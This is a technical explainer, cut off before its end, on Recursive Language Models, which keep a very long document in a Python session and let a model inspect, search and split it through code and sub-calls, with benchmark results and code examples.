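# How Recursive Language Models read very long documents through a Python environment

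## Why very long inputs are hard for language models

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is an ordinary language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, inside a program that stores a long document in a Python variable instead of putting it directly into the model's input. The model writes code to search the document and split it up, calls other models on the pieces, and builds an answer from their results. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method for inputs far longer than a model can take in at once, and for shorter inputs that models can fit but handle badly.

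### Tokens and the context window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, averaging about four characters in English. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in during one call. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026) reports a window of 272,000 tokens for GPT-5, its main test model. That is roughly 1.1 million characters, or two ordinary novels. The paper's largest test supplies a thousand documents at once, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, or 22 to 40 times GPT-5's window.

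Vendors sometimes advertise a context window larger than the longest prompt a user can send, because the total includes room for the model's output. Blackbox AI's *GPT-5.2 context limits* describes a later model in the same family with a documented window of 400,000 tokens, of which 272,000 are for the prompt and 128,000 for the output. A prompt longer than 272,000 tokens produces an error.

Context windows have grown since GPT-5. The developer documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists one million. Many documents that were too long for GPT-5 now fit, but the thousand-document test is still too long for either model.

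### Context rot

Even when a text fits in a model's context window, the model may not use all of it well. The fall in accuracy as the input grows within the window is called context rot.

Measuring the effect of input length takes some care because longer inputs often come with harder questions. In *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report on 18 models, Hong, Troynikov and Huber therefore kept the question fixed and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around the answer. They started from the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. They tested each setup at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew longer in all their experiments, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The stronger models could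 answer even these low-similarity questions when the input was short, so the questions alone were not too hard for them. The needle's position made no notable difference.

The same researchers also added distractors, which are sentences on the right topic that give the wrong answer. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The needle contained the correct answer, to write every week, while one distractor contained a college professor's advice to write every day. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop became more noticeable as the input grew.

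Hong and colleagues work at Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software and so could benefit from the finding. A separate study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), also found that models were less accurate on longer inputs, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. It used each model's best settings at each length, so poor settings at the longer length probably don't explain the loss. Much of the loss came from made-up answers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, invented answers about things absent from the documents in 42% of cases at the shorter length and 54% at the longer one.

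Those are mostly older models, and the newest have nearly closed the gap on tasks that only require finding information. One such task, MRCR, requires the model to find a particular instance of a request in a long conversation full of similar requests. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 100% on the eight-needle version at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8% in the longer range.

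Performance on other tasks still declines as inputs get longer. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between nodes and must trace paths through them. According to Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the path-tracing part at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. (The score is F1, which combines the share of correct items that the model listed with the share of listed items that were correct.) On an easier part, which only requires finding a node's immediate parents, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens. As Hong and colleagues point out, a longer GraphWalks input is also a bigger graph, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of a harder problem. In practice, though, questions about longer documents are usually harder too.

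### How the work grows with the document

Zhang and colleagues base their evaluation on the hypothesis that the input length at which a model starts to fail depends on how much work the task demands per token, so a model has no single effective context window. They sort tasks by how that work grows with input length.

The work needed to answer a question about a long file depends on the question. Suppose a file has *n* entries, each containing a user's number and a question typed by that user. Finding what user 4417 asked requires only one entry, however long the file is, so the amount of information needed is constant, or O(1). Counting the questions about places requires more work. The entries have no labels, and "Where is the Kiasma museum?" and "What's the capital of Peru?" share no keyword that identifies them as questions about places, so a reader has to judge every entry, and the work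 grows in proportion to *n*. Finding every pair of entries related in some way, such as two questions with the same answer, involves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the work grows with the square of *n*.

| Task | Items to consider, 1,000 entries | Items to consider, 2,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Find one user's question | 1 | 1 |
| Count the questions about places | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Compare every pair of entries | 499,500 | 1,999,000 |

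Some pair questions take less work than the last row suggests. If the relation depends only on each entry's label (for example, both entries are questions about places), a reader can label the 1,000 entries once and match the pairs with a few lines of ordinary code. Only the 1,000 labelling judgements then require understanding language, and the code does the other half million steps. A model that must do everything in its own context window can't hand the pairing to code.

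Three of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues use correspond to the three rows. S-NIAH is a needle-in-a-haystack test. OOLONG, by Amanda Bertsch and colleagues, requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a dataset and then aggregate the results. Zhang and colleagues added OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 new queries about pairs of entries in the same kind of data. They ran GPT-5 by itself on inputs from about 8,000 to 262,000 tokens, all within its context window. As the inputs grew, its performance held up well on S-NIAH but declined on OOLONG, and it declined at shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored close to zero at 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of the window.

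The length of document a model can handle depends on the task. A model can find one sentence in a million tokens and still fail to compare the entries in a file of thirty thousand tokens.

### The usual remedies

The most direct remedy is a longer window. More documents fit within the limit each year, and the MRCR scores show that training can greatly reduce context rot on finding tasks. Zhang doubts that longer windows alone will be enough. In an interview with VentureBeat, Zhang cited an "entropy argument" that the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the effective window. Zhang did not explain the argument in the interview, and million-token windows have since become standard, so it is better read as a claim about how much training a model needs to use a long window well than as a limit on window size. Long prompts are also expensive for users. OpenAI charges $10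 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The input therefore costs $2.50 for a 250,000-token prompt and $18 for a 900,000-token prompt.

Retrieval leaves most of the document out. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program splits the text into passages, ranks them against the question and gives the model only the best matches. Some rankers, such as BM25, score a passage by the words it shares with the question and give rare words more weight. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. With either method, a passage ranks highly only if it resembles the question. Hong and colleagues quote an example from an earlier benchmark, NoLiMa, in which the question is which character has been to Helsinki and the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma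 museum. The museum is in Helsinki, but a word-matching ranker can't make that connection because the passage and the question share no important words. Retrieval also tends to bring in distractors, since a good distractor closely matches the question. Nor can a short list of best matches show how many entries are about places, because the model needs every entry to count them.

Compaction covers the whole text but loses detail. When the context window fills past some threshold, the model summarises what it has read so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. Coding agents, which can work for hours and build up long records of commands and results, rely on it heavily. Zhang and colleagues object that compaction presumes some early details can safely be forgotten. Whether they can depends on the task. For the counting question, the summary only has to record a running total,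 such as 212 place questions so far. To compare every new entry with every old one, the summary would have to preserve something about each old entry, so it would grow with the document. OpenAI describes a similar loss in practice, noting that each compaction can leave out why an attempted fix failed or how a component behaves. To address this, its coding agent Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows, which is a step towards storing the full text where the model can go back to it.

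### A Python session

An RLM stores the text in a running Python session. Python is a programming language, and a session of this kind executes a piece of code, prints the result, and waits for more. Programmers call it a REPL, for read-eval-print loop. Three lines are enough to show why it suits long documents:

```python
text = open("archive.txt").read()
print(len(text))
print(text[:200])
```

The first line reads a file and stores its contents in a variable called `text`, without printing anything. The second prints the number of characters, and the third prints the first 200 of them. If the file holds 40 million characters, about 10 million tokens, the second line prints only `40000000`. Whoever is typing learns how big the file is and how it begins by reading perhaps 60 tokens. The session keeps its variables between steps, so all of `text` remains available to later commands.

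Computers have long handled data too big for RAM, their fast but small working memory, by keeping it on a hard drive and fetching chunks when a program needs them. TechTalks' *Recursive Language Models* compares the context window to RAM and the Python variable to the hard drive.

### Where the method came from

Zhang and Khattab first described the idea in October 2025, in a post on Zhang's website that included early tests with GPT-5. Zhang was then about six weeks into graduate school, according to *Alex L. Zhang*, a 2026 profile in Scientific American. The profile dates the post to 2024, but that cannot be right because GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Kraska joined them for the full paper, posted on arXiv on 31 December 2025. The paper systematically compared the idea with rival methods on several long-context benchmarks, using two large models.

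Press coverage in January 2026 slightly overstated the results. TechTalks used "infinite context" in a headline on 26 January, but the longest inputs in the paper's main comparison are 11 million tokens. VentureBeat wrote that an RLM's performance "holds steady" as tasks get more complex, while Zhang and colleagues say that it declines more slowly than GPT-5's. In the same VentureBeat article, Zhang more cautiously described RLMs as a complement to retrieval, not a replacement for it.

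The authors have revised the paper twice. The version of 28 January 2026 added a small model, Qwen3-8B, that they had trained to work as an RLM. The current version is dated 11 May 2026 (Buteau, *Long context needs recursion not bigger windows*). It added comparisons with commercial-grade coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which could also keep the document in a file outside the context window, and extended the tests of growing input from 262,144 tokens to 1,048,576. The January version had compared recursion depths zero and one, and the May version added depths two and three. Recursion depth is the number of levels of model calls that the program allows. At depth zero, the model has the Python session but cannot call other models. At depth one, the code can call ordinary models, and at depths two and three it can call further RLMs.

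## Keeping the document in Python instead of the model's context

To its user, an RLM looks like any other language model, taking in text and returning text. Zhang and colleagues define it as a scaffold around an ordinary model, a program that controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. They call the ordinary model *M*, the size of its context window in tokens *K*, the prompt *P* and the response *Y*. A plain call passes *P* to *M*, so it fails when *P* is longer than *K*. An RLM instead keeps *P* in the Python session and gives *M* only a short description of it.

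The system is meant to accept inputs far longer than *K*, produce outputs of any length, and do an amount of "semantic work" that grows with the length of the prompt, or with its square. Semantic work means judgements that require understanding language, such as whether a question is about a place. Accepting a long input is not enough, because a counting question still requires a judgement on every entry.

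The name "Recursive Language Model" relies on a broad sense of "language model". In the README of the RLM software package, a language model is a probabilistic mapping from text to text. A program that takes in text, calls models and returns text also fits that description, so it is recursive in the sense that it is a language model that calls language models. A programmer who already uses a model can replace `llm.completion(prompt, model)` with `rlm.completion(prompt, model)`.

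### The loop, line by line

The paper's Algorithm 1 has nine lines. In Python-like notation, they are:

```python
state = start_session(prompt=P)
state = add_function(state, sub_rlm)
hist = [metadata(state)]
while True:
    code = M(hist)
    state, stdout = run(state, code)
    hist = hist + [code, metadata(stdout)]
    if "Final" in state:
        return state["Final"]
```

Suppose *P* is an archive of 40 million characters, about 10 million tokens, in which each line contains a question typed by a user. The task is to count the questions about places.

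The first line starts a Python session and stores the archive in a variable, which Zhang and colleagues' software names `context`. The model has received no input yet. Their documentation lists the design's components, starting with a session that keeps its variables between turns.

The second line adds a function that sends a new prompt to a model and returns its reply. Each use of this function is called a sub-call. Code can call it like any other Python function, so it can run inside a loop and its replies can be stored in a list.

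The third line creates `hist`, the history. It is the only input to the root model, which writes the code and decides when to stop. At the start, `hist` contains only metadata: the prompt's length, a short prefix, and instructions for reading other parts. The metadata has a constant size, so it takes up no more of the context window for a prompt of 40 million characters than for one of 40,000.

The program then starts a loop. On each turn, the root model reads the history and writes code, which the session runs. The code may change variables or print text, which the program collects as `stdout` (standard output). The program adds the code to the history, along with metadata about the printed text (again, a short prefix and a length). If the code has created a variable called `Final`, the program returns its value as the response. Otherwise, the root model takes another turn.

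For the archive, the first turn might only print the first 500 characters, to show the root model how the lines look. The second turn could do nearly all the work:

```python
counts = []
for i in range(0, len(context), 500_000):
    piece = context[i:i + 500_000]
    reply = llm_query("How many of these questions are about "
                      "places? Reply with a number only.\n" + piece)
    counts.append(int(reply))
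print(len(counts), sum(counts))
```

`llm_query` is the sub-call function, and the paper's system prompt gives the capacity of one sub-call as roughly 500,000 characters. The loop makes 80 sub-calls, which together cover the whole archive. The root model receives two numbers. In the third turn it writes `Final = sum(counts)`, and the run ends with perhaps a few hundred tokens added to the history.

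This code is crude. It can split a question between two pieces, and it relies on each sub-call to count correctly over about 125,000 tokens, a length at which context rot may well cause mistakes. Smaller pieces would probably be more accurate but would take more calls. The algorithm leaves such choices to the root model.

DSPy, a Python framework for building programs out of model calls, has adopted the same loop in its *RLM* module. On each turn, the module gives the model the metadata and the history so far, and the model replies with some reasoning and one block of code. All the code in a run shares one session.

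### Why the program shortens the output

Storing the archive in a variable would achieve little if the root model could then print all of it. The short command `print(context)` would output 10 million tokens, about 37 times GPT-5's window. Even printing 50,000 tokens a turn would fill the window after five turns.

So the program limits what each turn can add. If every turn adds at most *c* tokens to a history that must fit within *K*, there is room for about *K*/*c* turns. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and an illustrative *c* of 2,000, that gives

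272,000 / 2,000 = 136 turns.

The opening instructions also take up space, but at under 2,000 tokens or so they cost only about one turn.

The bound applies to turns, not to how much text can be read, because a single turn can launch any number of sub-calls. The root model could take in at most 272,000 tokens across all 136 turns, or 2.7% of the archive, but the loop above reads the whole archive in one turn. Zhang and colleagues call the shortening of printed output "key" because it forces the root model to handle long text through variables and sub-calls. In the system prompt, they tell the model that printed output will be truncated and advise it to use sub-calls to analyze variables.

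Shortening the output loses less than compaction does, because the full text is still in the session. If a search finds 200 matches but only the first 20 are visible, the model can print the next 20, provided its code saved the matches in a list. However, the root model has to judge the document from fragments. If the lines change format halfway through a file, code written after printing only the beginning may silently skip half the entries.

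The value of *c* has to cover the model's code as well as printed output, because Algorithm 1 adds that code to the history in full. The bound therefore holds only if something also limits how much the model writes. In one training experiment, Zhang and colleagues capped each turn's output at 4,096 tokens and each run at 20 turns, so the root model could write at most 81,920 tokens in a run.

Most runs will end long before they fill the context window. By default, the RLM client forces a final answer after 30 turns, according to its documentation. At 2,000 tokens a turn, 30 turns use 60,000 tokens, or 22% of GPT-5's window. The turns would have to average about 9,000 tokens to fill it.

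The *K*/*c* limit isn't fundamental either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the root model's own history could also go into a variable, although they generally prefer to limit the number of turns. In persistent mode, their software does something similar between runs by keeping earlier conversations in the session as variables. RLM 0.1.3, released in June 2026, can also summarise a run's history as it grows. This is compaction again, but it affects only the record of code and output and leaves the document intact.

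### A common scaffold for comparison

Many existing agents can also run code, search documents and call other models. Zhang and colleagues argue that these agents are nonetheless far less capable on long inputs, and they wrote Algorithm 2 to show why:

```python
actions = [Finish, Exec, Search, sub_llm]
hist = [metadata(actions), P]             # flaw 1
while True:
    action, val = M(hist)
    if action == Finish:
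        return val                        # flaw 2
    out = run(action, val)                # flaw 3
    hist = hist + [action, val, out]
    if tokens(hist) > K:
        hist = compact(hist)
```

On each turn the model chooses an action and writes the text that goes with it: an answer for `Finish`, code for `Exec`, a query for `Search`, or a prompt for `sub_llm`.

**The prompt is in the context window.** The second line puts *P* into the history. If *P* is longer than *K*, the agent has to compact it, but the algorithm as written would fail on the first call to the model because it checks the length only at the end of a turn. Real compaction agents, including the one in the paper's experiments, split an oversized document and summarise it in parts.

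Even a prompt that fits causes trouble, because the code has no way to refer to it. Zhang and colleagues describe what is missing as a "symbolic handle". In an RLM the expression `context[0:2000000]` picks out two million characters and costs the model a handful of tokens. Without a handle, the model must retype any passage that it wants its code to process. One of the paper's comparison methods is close to this. It uses CodeAct, an agent design in which the model acts by writing Python, and adds a function for sub-calls. The CodeAct system prompt tells the model that its code runs in a fresh environment and must contain all the data it needs. (The same prompt also states that variables persist between steps, so the instructions contradict each other, and a model might reasonably retype text that it had already stored.)

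This flaw is serious but easy to fix. An agent can keep the document in a file and open it with code, a technique called context offloading. Zhang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code both ways on their thousand-document benchmark. It ran into the context limit and scored zero when the documents were in the prompt, but scored 84% when they were in a file.

Algorithm 2 ends when the model chooses `Finish` and writes its answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the context window. This leaves enough room for a name or a count, but not for the answers to some of the pair questions. If 1,000 users each asked about a place, they form 499,500 pairs. Listing the pairs by five-digit user numbers, at about 15 characters a pair, takes 7.5 million characters, or roughly 1.9 million tokens, which is more than GPT-5 could write in one response. In an RLM, two nested loops build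 the list in a variable, and the program returns the variable.

An agent that can write files can avoid this limit too. In a later experiment on long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues had the RLM itself save its answer to a text file and graded only the file.

**Code cannot make sub-calls.** In Algorithm 2, running code and calling another model are separate actions, so delegating the archive in 80 pieces would take 80 `sub_llm` actions. Some agents can request several actions in one turn, which would save turns, but the model would still have to write every request, including the text of each piece, for a total of 10 million tokens. In practice, an agent of this kind delegates a few tasks that it can describe briefly.

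Zhang and colleagues think this may be the most important of their three objections, and it is the hardest to answer by rearranging files. A file gives the agent's code access to the whole document, but the code still can't pick out the questions about places unless it can send them to a model. Zhang and colleagues therefore make a sub-call a function in the code. In the README for RLM, they say they want to move away from the current standard, in which a model requests each tool or helper model by writing a structured record in JSON format.

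The algorithms also differ in a way the paper doesn't number: Algorithm 2 adds every output to the history in full. One long search result can therefore fill the context window, even if the prompt was short.

Algorithm 2 is a composite and does not describe every competing method. A coding agent that keeps the document in one file and writes long results to another has only the last of Algorithm 2's flaws, and only if the agent's code cannot call a model. That flaw hardly matters for questions that a keyword search can answer.

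### The instructions to the root model

In the main experiments, a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that precedes everything else, tells an ordinary model what to do. Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt for every task. It begins by telling the model that it must answer "a query with associated context" and can work on that context in a Python environment. After a sentence of metadata, it lists what the environment contains: the `context` variable, the `llm_query` function and the ability to print. It then gives the warning about truncated output and advises the model to look through the entire context and decide how to divide it up.

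The longest part of the prompt is a set of worked code examples, which cover searching for a "magic number", reading a book section by section, and handling a large set of documents and a file divided by headings. The prompt ends by explaining how to return an answer. The examples are rough, and the one about the book reads from a variable, `buffers`, that it never creates, so running it as written would cause an error. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that including examples of this kind greatly improved GPT-5's results on OOLONG, even when an example had nothing to do with the task.

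The prompt needs adjusting from model to model. The original, written for GPT-5, needed an added warning for Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from Alibaba that otherwise made far too many sub-calls. For the small Qwen3-8B, the limits stated in the prompt were changed to match its context window of about 32,000 tokens.

### Where the software departs from the definition

By the definition, the whole prompt goes into the Python variable, including the question, but the software lets the user keep the question separate. The `completion` function in the RLM client takes a `prompt`, which becomes the `context` variable, and an optional `root_prompt`, which only the root model sees. The code in *RLM System Prompts and Parsing Utilities for the REPL Environment*, a port based on the authors' repository, repeats the `root_prompt` to the model on every turn. OpenEnv, an open-source library of environments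 for AI agents, also takes the context and the task as separate inputs.

The paper's experiments appear to have worked this way. In a published run on the thousand-document benchmark, GPT-5's first code searched for "beauty pageant", a phrase from the question. GPT-5 had not yet printed anything, so it must have already had the question.

Keeping the question in the model's context is a sensible change for most uses, because a question is usually short and the model then doesn't have to look for it. But someone has to separate the question from the document beforehand, whereas the definition describes a system that accepts a prompt of any structure. The benchmark results therefore give little evidence of how well an RLM would find an instruction in the middle of a long prompt.

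If the user leaves out `root_prompt`, the software follows the definition and puts the request itself into `context`. The root model then has to print that variable to learn its task. The README's first example, which asks for the first 100 powers of two, works this way.

The metadata also differs. Algorithm 1 includes a short prefix of the text, but the paper's system prompt has only one sentence of metadata, which gives the context's type, its total length in characters, and the lengths of its chunks. In a list of 1,000 documents, each document is a chunk, so the root model can use the lengths, but not a prefix, to work out how many documents there are and how many might fit in one sub-call.

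A full list of lengths, however, grows with the number of documents. Documents in the thousand-document test average about 33,000 characters, so each length has about five digits and the list would take around 7,000 characters. For a million documents, it would take around 7 million characters. The port therefore gives only the first 100 lengths and the number of remaining chunks.

Because there is no prefix, the root model starts without any of the document and usually has to use its first turn to print some. It does have the question, so it might answer from memory. To discourage this, the port adds a first-turn message telling the model that it has not yet seen the context and should not give a final answer yet.

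The port's handling of printed output is less complete. The function that prepares the output for the model passes on everything the code printed, along with any error message, without shortening it. The *K*/*c* argument depends on a limit to this output, so the environment that runs the code has to impose one. Anyone who reuses the prompts and this function with a different environment would need to add a limit there.

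The implementation also differs from Algorithm 1 in its sub-calls and in how it returns answers. Algorithm 1 adds a function that calls another RLM, but in the main GPT-5 experiments Zhang and colleagues used a default recursion depth of one, so the function called an ordinary model, the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Algorithm 1 always returns a variable, while the software also lets the root model write its answer directly, as in Algorithm 2. Direct answers have the same length limit as in Algorithm 2, so the root model has to return a variable when the answer is long.

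## How the model inspects, searches and splits the document

Much of the root model's code is ordinary text processing that calls no other model. Python can search millions of tokens in under a second at almost no cost. The user pays only for the code the root model writes and the printed output it reads.

### Printing a sample

Most runs begin with a look at the text:

```python
print(type(context), len(context))
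print(context[:500])
```

Zhang and colleagues published a run on OOLONG-Pairs in which Qwen3-Coder first printed the file's length and its first 500 characters. This output showed that the file had 76,803 characters and held 787 general-knowledge questions, one per line, whose answers fell into six unlabelled categories. The model then split the text at line breaks and printed the first ten lines. These showed that each entry had a date, a user number and a question, separated by double bars, so the model could write code to extract any of the three. The file had 794 lines because it also contained instructions and blank lines, so code that counted every line as a question would count seven too many.

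Checking the type matters because `context` may be one long string or a list of documents, and the same Python often runs on both with different results. `context[:500]` returns the first 500 characters of a string but the first 500 documents of a list. The loop `for doc in context` goes through a list one document at a time but a string one character at a time. On a string, a search for "festival" inside that loop would find nothing, and Python would report no error. Zhang and colleagues use such a loop as the search example in their prompt for RLMs without sub-calls. The prompt also states the type, so the model can avoid the mistake.

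To guard against a change of format later in the file, the model can test every line against the expected pattern and print only the exceptions:

```python
lines = context.splitlines()
odd = [x for x in lines if " || Instance: " not in x]
print(len(lines), len(odd), odd[:10])
```

On the OOLONG-Pairs file this should find seven odd lines. Several hundred would mean that part of the file has another format.

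*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), a follow-up paper on training, uses a newer system prompt. The prompt warns the model that the session shows only what `print` outputs, whereas many interactive Python tools also display the value of the last line. It also gives the limit on printed output, about 20,000 characters or 5,000 tokens per block of code.

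*Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow*, a blog post from February 2026, describes a longer inspection, in which the model Kimi K2 had to find which celebrities appeared most often in a collection of image-generation prompts too large for any context window. Within a limit of five turns, it sampled the data, tested an approach, applied it on a larger scale and answered correctly. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost track of its progress and used up its turns without answering. This is only one task, but it suggests that inspecting a document through code requires a fairly strong model.

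### Searching for keywords

Once the root model knows the format, it can look for particular words. Python's regular expressions are patterns that describe the text to find. In the one below, `\b` marks the edge of a word and the vertical bar means "or":

```python
import re
pattern = re.compile(r"\b(festival|pageant)\b", re.IGNORECASE)
hits = [(i, m.start()) for i, doc in enumerate(context)
        for m in pattern.finditer(doc)]
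print(len(hits))
for i, pos in hits[:10]:
    print(i, context[i][max(0, pos - 200):pos + 200])
```

The code prints the number of matches before it prints any text, so the model can narrow a pattern that matches 5,000 times.

Keyword search fails when the words in a text don't reliably indicate its meaning, as with the questions about places. A search for "where" misses many of them, and adding place names brings in wrong matches. For example, the OOLONG-Pairs question of what the letters D.C. stand for in Washington, D.C. contains a place name but is about an abbreviation. Zhang and colleagues saw RLMs without sub-calls fall back on keyword rules like these.

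Coding assistants have a related problem. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), most commercial assistants search with grep, a command-line tool that matches text. Grep finds words well, but it treats a program as plain text, so it does not show which function calls which or how a setting passes from one file to another. The assistant has to work out these links through repeated searches.

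### A search through a thousand documents

One published run shows how much reading a good search can save. For query 74 of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions require combining clues from several documents, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The task is to name the winner of the beauty pageant at the thirteenth anniversary of a town's yearly festival. The festival is named after a vegetable stew with fish and a salty condiment, but the question doesn't include the name of the stew or the town.

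GPT-5's first code searched for nine terms: "dinengdeng", "pinakbet", "bagoong", "Agoo", "La Union", "festival", "beauty pageant", "Miss" and "Dinengdeng Festival". Only "beauty pageant" appears word for word in the question, although "festival" and "Miss" are easy to derive from it. The other six came from GPT-5's own knowledge. Dinengdeng and pinakbet are vegetable dishes from the northern Philippines, bagoong is the salty fermented paste that flavors them, and Agoo is a town in the province of La Union. GPT-5 had in effect guessed the stew, the town and the festival before reading any of the documents. It also had no example of searching to follow, because the "magic number" example in its system prompt passes text to a sub-call and does not search for words.

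The search took 0.158 seconds. It printed up to five matches per term with 400 characters on each side, so the output was at most 45 snippets, or about 36,000 characters (9,000 tokens), roughly 0.1% of the collection. A snippet from document 6 (the seventh, because Python counts from zero) looked promising, and a sub-call on it returned the name Maria Dalmacio. GPT-5 then made two more sub-calls. The first, on the same article, returned that the celebration was the thirteenth, held in 2017, and that Maria Camille Dalmacio had won Miss Agoo 2017. The second removed the middle name, because the answer needed only the first and last names. The final answer, Maria Dalmacio, was correct.

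These checks could catch a misreading of the article, but they were weaker evidence that it was the right article. The date does support the choice, since a thirteenth celebration in 2017 puts the first in 2004 or 2005, within the question's range of 1995 to 2005.

The whole run cost $0.079. Reading everything in fragments of about 125,000 tokens would have taken about 66 calls. Zhang and colleagues' cost estimates imply a price of $0.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5-mini, so the input alone would have cost about $2.08, or 26 times as much as the run. Most questions don't go this smoothly, and the average run on this benchmark cost $0.99.

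The search code was also less reliable than the result suggests. It ignored case and word boundaries, so "Agoo" also matched "lagoon" and "bagoong", and "Miss" matched "permission". It went through the documents in order and stopped after five matches per term, so the first few documents could easily supply all five for a common word such as "festival". The right article happened to be seventh in the list. Searching for a rare word like "dinengdeng" would probably have found it anywhere, but searching for "festival" would probably have missed it at position 700.

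### When the guess is wrong

If GPT-5 had not known about the stew, its search might have found nothing. That failure is the easiest to recover from, because the code prints "No hits" and the root model can try other words on its next turn. But the right words may be hard to guess. In its checking call, GPT-5 gave "For 13 years now" as an example of how the article might mark the anniversary, and a search for "thirteenth" or "13th" would miss that wording. After a few failed searches, the model can still use sub-calls to read everything.

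A plausible but wrong match is harder to notice. The question mentions other places in the region that use the same product in their celebrations. A search for "bagoong" could lead to one of those festivals, perhaps with its own pageant and winner. The code would run without errors, and the model could catch the mistake only by comparing the result with the other clues. Counting has a similar weakness, because a search that finds 40 of 60 relevant entries doesn't show that 20 are missing.

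Some questions have no good keywords. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) contains five search tasks built around such questions. In one, the system gets a vague recollection of an exchange in a US congressional hearing, without names, dates or the original wording, and must find the passage among 213,650. BM25, which ranks passages by matching words, never placed the right passage in its top ten, and placed it in the top 100 for only 1.6% of the questions. The researchers also tested an agent in which GPT-5.2 wrote queries, read the results and searched again, for four rounds. Even with embeddings, the agent found the passage only 18.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 was much better at recognising the passage than at finding it. When the researchers put the right passage into a pool of about 300 candidates, the model ranked it in the top ten 95.7% of the time.

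Rewriting the query can make search results worse. In a task that required finding other texts by the same author, Google's embedding model scored 0.164 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. When GPT-5.2 rewrote the query first, the score fell to 0.018, perhaps because the rewriting kept the query's topic but not its style.

Tchuindjo and colleagues removed shared wording from most of these tasks, so the tasks show close to the worst case for keyword search. By their measure, ordinary search tools already recover much of what a strong model can recognise in BrowseComp-Plus, so success on that benchmark is weak evidence that an RLM can handle questions without keywords. In a small test by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, an RLM using the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 13.5 on OBLIQ-Bench's mathematics task, where the system must find problems that share a proof technique. The same model scored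 higher, 15.6, when it took in the whole collection of about 278,000 tokens directly.

The newer prompt includes explicit advice on when to search. If a keyword search would locate the answer, the root model should run it and read the passage itself. If the text is far larger than about 2 million characters, the model should first filter it in Python or use a cheap first round of sub-calls to narrow the candidates. Filtering by keyword saves money, but it can remove relevant passages that don't contain the keywords, and later calls never receive them.

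### Splitting the text

When a search isn't enough, the root model can split the document and send every piece to a sub-call. GPT-5 did this when it had to choose the correct one of four long statements about a code repository of about 900,000 tokens. It divided the repository into parts, used sub-calls to collect clues from each, and chose the right statement, at a cost of $0.27.

The simplest split is by fixed size, as in the earlier counting example, here with an overlap between pieces:

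```python
size, overlap = 400_000, 2_000
pieces = [context[i:i + size]
          for i in range(0, len(context), size - overlap)]
```

Splitting the document into overlapping pieces works on any string, but the positions of the cuts don't depend on what the text contains. The overlap keeps a short entry whole in at least one piece when a cut falls in the middle of it. It also puts some entries in two pieces, so a count would include them twice.

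For a file with one entry per line, it is safer to split by line:

```python
lines = context.splitlines()
batches = [lines[i:i + 100] for i in range(0, len(lines), 100)]
```

In the OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder also classified its questions in batches of 100 lines. Splitting by line count fails when an entry runs over several lines, because a batch can end partway through it. It also fails when a file has no line breaks, as is common for data that programs write for other programs, because a 40-million-character file could then end up in one batch.

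Reports and manuals often have headers, which keep related text together:

```python
parts = re.split(r"(?m)^## (.+)$", context)
intro = parts[0]
sections = list(zip(parts[1::2], parts[2::2]))
```

The parentheses in the pattern make Python keep each header, so `sections` pairs every header with the text below it. The text before the first header goes into `intro`. The loop in the header example from Zhang and colleagues' prompt starts at the first header and skips any introduction. If no header in the document matches the pattern, `sections` is empty, and a loop over it does nothing and raises no error. Sections can also vary greatly in length, and one may be too long for a single sub-call.

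A list of documents already has natural boundaries, so the code only needs to group them:

```python
groups, size = [[]], 0
for doc in context:
    if groups[-1] and size + len(doc) > 400_000:
        groups.append([])
        size = 0
    groups[-1].append(doc)
    size += len(doc)
```

About 12 BrowseComp-Plus documents of average length fit in a group. A single document longer than the limit would still need to be split. A harder problem arises when the clues are in different groups. If one document names the town and another lists pageant winners by town, a model that reads only the second document cannot identify the relevant winner. The root model would have to find the town first and then search again.

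Splitting the document sensibly helps little if the code doesn't process every piece. In a published OOLONG run, the model had to compare how often two categories occurred among 3,182 questions, and the file included an instruction not to estimate. Qwen3-Coder's main loop still covered only the first 1,000 questions. Its answer was correct, probably because a sample is often enough to show which of two categories is more common. If the task had asked for an exact count, the answer would almost certainly have been wrong.

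Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab found a similar weakness when they trained a coding agent called Pi on short documents. It learned to read fixed subsets of the data, which did not work on longer documents. A loop that runs to `len(context)` avoids this because it covers the whole document, whatever its length.

### The first split

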